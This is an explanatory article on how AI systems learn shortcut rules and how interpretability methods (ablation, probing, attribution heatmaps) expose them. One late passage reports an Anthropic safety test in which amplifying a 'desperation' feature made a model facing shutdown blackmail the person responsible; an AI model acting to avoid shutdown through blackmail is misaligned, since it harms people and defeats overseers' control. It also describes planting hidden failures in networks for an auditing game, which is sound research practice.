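# Inspecting which features an AI system uses, and finding wrong rules it has learned

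## How a system can give right answers by a wrong rule

A machine-learning system learns from examples how to sort photographs, answer questions or play games, and its makers mostly judge it by how often it is right. But some systems are right for a reason their makers would reject. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. Inspection methods are meant to expose such cases by showing which features a system relies on. A feature is any property of the input or of the system's internal state that can affect its output.

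The horse Hans belonged to a schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. A commission that examined Hans in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, which he described in *Clever Hans* (1907). In one series, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear and asked for the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither man knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when both knew the total. Hans also had to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89 percent of trials when the questioner was in view and in 6 percent when the questioner was certainly out of view.

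The cue was a slight movement of the questioner's head. Questioners bent forward to watch the hoof and, when the taps reached the right number, jerked their heads upward without noticing. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. He also found that a questioner could stand with his back to Hans and still stop the tapping with his head. This conflicts with *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which traces how the horse's name entered machine learning and places the cue in the questioners' facial expressions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known machine counterpart, an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

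### What training rewards

Most of the systems that people want to inspect are neural networks. A network is a long calculation in layers. A photograph goes in as a list of numbers for its pixels, each layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last layer gives a score for every possible answer. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Each comes from a small unit, or neuron, and Lapuschkin and colleagues write the calculation for neuron *j* as

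$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are activations from the layer before, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a neuron has incoming activations 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the neuron's activation is 0. If the second weight were −1, the activation would be 1. Activations differ from one photograph to the next, but the weights are fixed after training.

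Training adjusts a network's weights, which start at random values. The developers supply labelled examples and a formula, called the loss, that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. A computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The loss depends only on the answers and the labels, so two sets of weights that give the same answers on the training examples have the same loss, even if they reach those answers in different ways.

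In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate them: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. People use shape, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions.

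Ordinary training leans towards simple functions, and a common loss formula encourages a network to stop learning once it has one good predictor. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this "simplicity bias" as a preference for features that are easy to fit, such as background textures or watermarks. But a network does not always learn an easy wrong rule that is present in the data. For *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained AI agents that could call a search engine or run code, and added search-related tags to factual questions during training. The agents then ran needless searches on mathematics problems that carried such a tag, and search use rose by as much as 39.2 points on one set of school problems. When the researchers instead added code-related tags to mathematics problems during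 training, the agents hardly changed how often they ran code on factual questions.

### Two rules with one score

Developers hold some examples back from training and test the network on those, which catches a network that has only memorised its training set. This test misses the rule the network learned for stars and moons, because the held-out pictures have the same layout as the training pictures.

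Suppose a company collects 1,000 photographs of cows, 980 of them on grass, and 1,000 of camels, 980 of them on sand. Its test photographs come from the same source in the same proportions. One network classifies photographs by the animal's shape. It gets 2 percent wrong, regardless of the ground, because some animals are far away or partly out of the frame. Another network labels photographs "cow" if they show grass and "camel" if they show sand.

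| Cow photographs in the test | Right by the shape rule | Right by the grass rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the same source, 980 on grass | 980 | 980 |
| The 20 of these without grass | 19 or 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 new ones, all on beaches | 980 | 0 |

Both networks score 98 percent, and the camels give the same result. Even a flawless shape rule would score only two points higher, and a maker who sees 98 percent has little reason to think the other 2 percent are anything but ordinary mistakes. The 20 cows without grass in the held-out test are evidence of the grass rule, but someone has to score them separately to see it, and would probably do that only if they already suspected the ground. If all 1,000 cows had stood on grass, the test would have contained no such evidence, and the grass rule would have scored higher, with every cow right against 980 for the shape rule.

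The cows and camels come from a thought experiment by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They partly blame the field's habit of pooling and shuffling all the data before splitting off a test set. If 80 percent of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90 percent in another, the difference suggests that grass is not what makes an animal a cow, but shuffling the data hides this difference.

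Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image tagger on a few photographs of real cows. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". This evidence is anecdotal, but they also ran a proper experiment with photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. A network misclassified 19 percent of new photographs from the cameras it had trained on and 41 percent from other cameras in the same region. Cropping the photographs to the animal reduced the error rates to 8 and 20 percent, so the rate still more than doubled at new sites. The surrounding scenery therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, and the error rates don't show what else contributes to it.

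Networks that have learned different rules can also get nearly the same held-out score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary held-out photographs, all 50 scored close to 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

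In those experiments several rules tie and chance picks one. D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a nastier situation, in which the wrong feature really does improve the score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the lesions that they judged cancerous. The ink carries the doctors' judgement, which may rest on things that no photograph shows, so the best-scoring rule has to use it. A small calculation by Arjovsky and colleagues shows how strong the pull can be. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the quantity $Y$ that we want to predict, and $X_2$ an after-effect of $Y$, as the ink is an after-effect of the diagnosis:

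$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

If $X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$, the linear rule with the smallest squared error gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. For $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. The rule gives $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, ten times the weight of $X_1$, the cause, which is correct for this data. But the rule fails when something other than $Y$ starts to determine $X_2$. Training on more data from the same source would not prevent this, because it would lead to the same weights.

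### Wrong rules, shortcuts and plain mistakes

A *wrong rule* is a learned way of deciding that departs from what the task's makers intended, even if it scores well on the available tests. A *shortcut* is a wrong rule that relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in general. The grass rule is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. That rule is also wrong, but it isn't a shortcut by this definition, because it exploits a loophole in the scoring rather than a misleading coincidence in the data.

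Researchers use the term "shortcut" differently, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves count the Tetris trick as one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the system is in use. The looser wording covers both the surgical ink and the stars and moons, while this definition fits only the first well. In the stars and moons example, shape alone settles the answer, so location adds no information even in training, yet the network went by location.

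A wrong rule differs from random error because its mistakes are predictable. The grass network misclassifies exactly the 20 cows photographed without grass, so anyone who knows the rule can predict which photographs it will get wrong. The shape network also misclassifies 20 cows, but those mistakes have nothing in common that would help anyone predict the next one.

Learning a wrong rule is also different from lacking ability. A network that cannot tell cows from camels scores about 50 percent on any test of this task, and one that has memorised its training photographs fails on the held-out ones. The grass network does well on both sets because its rule works on both, but it will call an empty meadow a cow with full confidence. Geirhos and colleagues cite a real network that labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. They add that larger datasets do not remove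 the opportunities to learn such rules. The problem has continued in models developed since then. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that models which take in both images and text may still rely on the background when the object is missing or unclear.

All of this assumes that the makers' intention is known. Sometimes it is not, and a rule that looks absurd can be a correct one that nobody had thought of.

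### The case for looking inside

If the score cannot distinguish the two networks, developers can try inspecting the networks themselves. Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team working on how to understand neural networks, was an early advocate of doing this as a safety check. The fullest early statement of his position is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 essay in which another researcher paraphrased it; Olah replied that the essay was pretty accurate. On this view, inspection gives developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second stroke. They examine what a system has learned before releasing it, and if it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another.

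Olah did not want finding wrong rules to depend on luck, and the essay describes an "auditing game" for measuring progress. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to find out what changed, using inspection tools and without looking at the network's errors. Researchers can score detection this way because the wrong rule is a *planted failure*, meaning one they trained into the system on purpose. The whole proposal assumes that the system is not actively deceiving the tools.

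The proposal is attractive, but it rests on several separate claims. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful: it correctly reports what the system uses.
2. The explanation covers errors that nobody suspected beforehand.
3. The person who reads it recognises the rule as wrong.
4. Inspection finds wrong rules that behavioural tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, would miss.

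None of these is trivial, and the horse gives reason to doubt two of them. An explanation can fit a fair number of observations and still be false, as von Osten's did. He believed that Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly. In his trials, 95 percent of 20 answers were wrong when he supposedly blocked the sound, and all 28 were right when he let it through. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the horse's hearing supposedly blocked, and also when he did not ask the question even inwardly.

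Inspection is worthwhile mainly because it can reveal errors that no one suspected. A developer who already suspects that a model recognizes cows by the grass around them can quickly check by testing it on photographs of cows on beaches. Without that suspicion, a reader may see an explanation that highlights the grass and find it sensible, since cows are often found in meadows. The error may also have no single location in the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found the effect of shortcuts spread throughout image networks, with early layers mostly picking up the misleading feature and later layers mostly losing the intended one.

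If the claim about behavioural tests is false, inspection could work perfectly and still be a waste of effort. The Hans case counts against the need for inspection, because Pfungst found the horse's cue entirely from the outside. He changed what Hans could see and what the questioner knew, watched the questioners closely, and then produced the cue himself. But he had only a few senses to rule out, whereas a photograph contains an enormous number of cues that a network could use.

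The later sections test these premises in turn: "Whether an explanation is faithful to the system", "Whether inspection finds errors nobody suspected", "Telling a wrong rule from a surprising correct one", and "Whether inspection adds anything to testing behaviour".

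## What it means for a system to use a feature

A cow classifier uses grass if its label depends on the grass, so that removing the grass would change the label. The claim that it "uses grass" can also mean only that the photograph contains grass, or that someone can tell from the network's activations whether grass is present, but neither of these is enough to count as use.

The shape network from the earlier example shows why it matters whether a network uses information or merely contains it. Its pasture photographs all contain grass, and its early layers may carry enough information about green texture for an outsider to tell pastures from beaches. But the network still labels a cow on a beach "cow" because it uses shape. A developer who found information about grass in the activations and concluded that the network had learned the grass rule would discard a good network. *Representation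 in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar philosophical criterion from Harding (2023), under which activations represent something only if the system uses that information to perform its task.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

A system uses a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, would change its output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to David Hume, who defined a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed, and to the philosopher David Lewis, who formalised it in 1973. The test is unusually easy to apply to neural networks because a researcher can rerun exactly the same calculation with one number changed.

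Let $f$ be the system, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the features of one input, and $x_i'$ a replacement value for feature $i$. The effect of the replacement is

$$\Delta_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_n)$$

If a network's "cow" score for a photograph falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the grass is repainted as sand, the effect of the grass is 0.7. The formula also applies inside the network, where $x_i$ is an activation and $f$ is the remaining layers. A single nonzero effect shows that the system uses the feature on that input. An effect of zero is much weaker evidence that the system doesn't use the feature, because another input or replacement value might give a different result.

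"Removing" a feature always means putting some other value in its place. Common choices are zero, the average over many inputs, and the value from a different input, which researchers call activation patching. None of them is neutral by default. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them all on one scale. They had language models judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a nearly identical one of the opposite truth value. If an activation is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then a replacement value $v$ amounts to a dose of

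$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 keeps the activation at its original value, 0 sets it to the midpoint between the original and its partner, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes further towards "false" than the false statement's own value does. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it. Two researchers can therefore both "remove" the activation and disagree about its effect without either making a mistake.

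The effect also depends on whether the claim is about one input or many. If a change raises the score by 0.5 on half the photographs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the system uses the feature every time. Averaging the absolute values of the effects avoids this. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that removing the same internal feature can shift the output in different directions in different contexts, because later layers process the altered activation together with everything else they receive.

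Editing an input can also make it unrealistic. If someone covers the grass with a grey rectangle, the network may be reacting to the rectangle. Edits to activations have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. In the paper's tests on real models, three popular intervention methods all produced activations outside the natural range.

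Changing a system's activations to test whether it uses a feature can produce activations that do not occur on ordinary inputs. This does no harm if the difference does not affect later layers. But an unnatural activation can activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and that pathway may produce the output the researcher predicted. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the system does not normally use. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial examples, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice.

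### Redundant and correlated features

Take three rules with two features each, and remove a feature by setting it to 0:

| $x_1, x_2$ | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a rule outputs the maximum of two features, and both are 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. Someone who removed one feature at a time would conclude that the rule uses neither. Mueller compares this with a puzzle about two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown a rock, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

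Removing features in every possible combination would solve the problem, but 30 features have over a billion combinations. Mueller recommends also switching features on where they are off, which takes less computation. Starting from (0, 0), setting either feature to 1 raises the maximum to 1, so this test finds both. Removal is still needed because, if the rule were the minimum of the two features, switching one on from (0, 0) would change nothing, while removing one from (1, 1) would lower the output to 0.

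It is less clear how common such redundancy is in large language models. In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated exactly this kind of redundancy in them, and that the contributions of different parts usually add up, which makes each one detectable. But researchers had seen parts of a model compensate for one another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) made another increase its effect.

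Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts of a system that compensate when a researcher removes a signal were already counteracting that signal, rather than starting up as a backup after the damage. They changed the signal step by step and measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict. A backup's contribution would have stayed flat until the signal was nearly gone and then risen. Instead, the contributions followed a roughly straight line, and 68 of the 81 parts had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them, support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. This evidence comes from a single true-or-false task in four models. Whether the compensating parts are backups or were active all along, removing one part can make it look less important than it is.

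Correlated features cause a different difficulty. In the table, the rules $x_1$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ agree whenever the two features are equal. Only the second rule uses $x_2$, but a test set with only such inputs cannot distinguish the rules, however large it is. Distinguishing them requires inputs where the features differ, as in the middle two rows. The 20 cows photographed without grass are natural examples. If the data contain no such inputs, someone has to make them, and they will be unlike anything in the data. So a researcher who insists on realistic inputs may be unable to find out which feature the system uses.

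Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show what goes wrong. Their argument concerns Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among features, but the core of it is simple. Let the rule be $f = x_1$, and let the two features always be equal in the data, at 0 half the time and at 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5. To judge $x_2$, keep it at 1 and draw replacement values for $x_1$. If they come only from cases where $x_2$ is 1, then $x_1$ is always 1 and the output is 1. That is 0.5 above average, so $x_2$ gets credit for a rule that ignores it. If the replacements come from all the data, the output averages 0.5 and $x_2$ rightly gets none. In general, for a set $T$ of features held at chosen values and the remaining features $X_{\bar T}$,

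$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

The $do$ means that someone has set the values rather than observed them. On the right, the remaining features keep their usual joint distribution regardless of $x_T$.

With the first kind of replacement, the rules $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ all get identical credit, because it draws only inputs on which the three rules agree. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that many ways of removing features approximate this kind of replacement, so the issue affects more than one method. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of replacement depends on the purpose. Scientists who want to discover which features go with an outcome may prefer replacements that respect the correlations between features. An applicant who wants to know why a model made a prediction needs replacements that break those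 correlations, as does anyone looking for a wrong rule.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Without changing the network, they run labelled sentences through it, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and fit a rule such as "past tense if $w \cdot h + b > 0$", where $w$ and $b belong to the probe. If the rule works on new sentences, the property is readable at that layer. But the procedure doesn't involve the network's output, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the property. For example, a layer might have two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, in a network whose output is just $h_1$. If $h_2$ tracks tense, a probe can read tense perfectly, yet erasing $h_2$ would not change any output.

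Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that trained networks can encode a property that is of no use in their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. This was about as accurate as for networks trained on the same number of sentences of mixed tense. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, still above chance.

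The more direct test is to remove the readable information and see whether the behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, erased from the activations the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured word prediction again. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

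| Property (all figures in percent) | Probe accuracy | Words right before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did no damage. Removing part of speech did a great deal of damage. Removing grammatical relations did even more, but little of that damage was specific to them, because the procedure had to erase 738 directions and erasing that many at random did nearly as much harm.

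The result for phrase boundaries applies only to runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so the model probably made some use of that information. The method also erases only what a linear rule can read, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that the researchers had removed from an earlier one.

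The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears in models larger than BERT. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. They split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features ranked high both for the probe and for their influence on the model's true-or-false answer. Removing these flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The difference shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 percent when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.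 We should expect some difference anyway, because they chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer.

A model can also use a property in a place that a particular erasure doesn't reach. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny language models to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but erasing that information had almost no effect. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 97 points on the harder tests, while cutting a random link lowered it by about one. Further interventions showed that the directions the probes read help to form the link between partners. The erasure therefore showed only that the model could do without those directions in the place where the researchers erased them.

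A system may use a feature even when a probe reads it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but they no longer influenced the answer.

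### Which internal features change behaviour

Researchers often label an internal feature by the text that activates it most strongly. That text is evidence of when the feature is active, but not of what the feature then does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured features' responses to input and effects on output separately in Gemma models. Features in early layers mostly detected patterns in the input, features in late layers mostly promoted particular words in the output, and few features did both.

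In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a note in *Circuits Updates* on telling such features apart. When the researchers asked a model "What is the color of grass?", two of its active features responded most strongly to text about green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting the first changed the model's answer from green to red, but inhibiting the second did not change it. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue, so the model used that feature for this question but not for the one about grass.

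The team then tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict its effect. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score was (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the right feature's rank and n is the number of candidates, so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5.

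| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its strongest later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding the connections helped, but even with all the information available, the right feature was often not ranked first. The test covered only ten groups, and the team asks readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

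Anthropic also tried the approach on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses and recognises the set-up as a test. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it. It was also the only one that produced blackmail when the researchers amplified it. That makes it a sensible feature to monitor, but because the unaltered model refused, the experiment only shows what the feature can do when amplified. It is still unknown whether the feature would contribute if a model blackmailed someone unprompted.

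## Attribution methods and the parts of the input that mattered

Attribution methods score every part of one input by how much it contributed to one output, so a developer does not have to guess beforehand which features matter. For a photograph, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, a copy of the picture in which the pixels with high scores are bright. A developer may then notice bright grass under a cow without having thought to test whether the network uses grass.

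"How much it contributed" has several reasonable definitions, though, and they give different numbers. Suppose a network's cow score depends on grass $g$ and shape $s$:

$$f(g, s) = 2g + s + gs$$

Both features are 1 in the photograph, so the score is 4. Most attribution methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of every feature. Here, both features and the score are 0 in the baseline. Grass alone adds 2 points and shape alone adds 1. The last point comes from the product $gs$ and is hard to attribute because it needs both features.

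### Five ways to divide a score

The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's value by its slope, meaning how fast the score rises when that feature increases slightly:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope is $2 + s = 3$ for grass and $1 + g = 2$ for shape, so the method gives 3 and 2. These add up to 5, one more than the cow score of 4, because each feature gets the full point from the product term. Each number still equals the drop in the score when only that feature is removed. Removing the grass lowers the score from 4 to 1, and removing the shape lowers it from 4 to 2.

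That match holds only because this score is linear in each feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where it fails. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though resetting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

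$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the cow example both features equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the slopes are $2 + \alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$. Their averages are 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4. The total always equals the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. In the flat example the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1.

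Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The method switches a model's features on one at a time, measures how much each changes the model's output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

| Order | Grass adds | Shape adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grass first | 2 | 2 |
| Shape first | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

For $n$ features, with $v(S)$ as the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the formula is

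$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular tool SHAP on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of dividing the score has a certain set of desirable properties.

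Adding grass to the empty baseline raises the score by 2, and removing grass from the photograph lowers it by 3. The attribution of 2.5 is the average of these two changes. It represents a fair share of the total, but no single edit to the photograph changes the score by that amount. For a developer who wants to know what will happen on a beach, the relevant figure is the drop of 3.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because both split the product evenly, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of 0 for both features and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller feature and limits the output all the way from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues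 call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result, but they are less neutral about computation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, too many to try every order of adding them, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the network as a sealed box. It makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the network on each, and fits a simple linear rule to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original:

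$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2$$

Here $z$ is a copy, $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present in it, and $\pi(z)$ is its weight. The fitted $w_i$ are the explanation. The paper is best known for its example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. With equal weights on the four possible combinations of grass and shape, the fit again gives 2.5 and 1.5, plus a constant of −0.25, so the simple rule predicts 3.75 for the photograph instead of 4. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the answers become 2.67 and 1.67, and they approach 3 and 2 as distant copies count for less. The result therefore depends on how the copies are weighted. SHAP's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression with weights chosen so that the answers are Shapley values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022)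 notes that Kernel SHAP saves computation by assuming that the features are independent, an assumption that is false for pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works inside the network. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, so that each neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

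The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. Dividing a neuron's share by contribution is awkward when some contributions are negative, and there are several rules for it. Suppose a neuron has a share of 4 to pass on, and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1. Three of these rules divide the share differently, but each gives scores that add up to 4. The formula above gives the inputs 6 and −2. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives 4 and 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues used that rule for most layers of their game-playing networks. For photographs they used one that doubles the positive side and subtracts the negative side, which would give 8 and −4.

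Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output on every input, because the scores depend on how each network computes its output. This is a defect for someone who wants to know which features the system uses.

The choice of baseline also affects the scores. With a black picture as the baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x_i' = 0$, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero even if the network relies on it. The black patches on a cow, for example, would get no credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them. They cite an experiment with six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was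 below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Some methods even give similar heatmaps after researchers scramble the network's weights, as discussed in the section on faithfulness.

### The horse classifier and its source tag

Despite these weaknesses, heatmaps have exposed wrong rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection, and the other was an older classifier that summarises small edge patterns and applies a linear rule to the summary. The network did better overall, with an average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking the right pictures first) of 72.1 against 60.0. On horses they were nearly level, at 81.6 and 80.5.

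The network's heatmaps for horse pictures were bright on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the picture's source. The researchers then checked the photographs and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. No one had noticed the tags, although the collection had been in use for almost a decade.

The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had helped the researchers decide what to edit, but the edits are stronger evidence that the older classifier used the tag.

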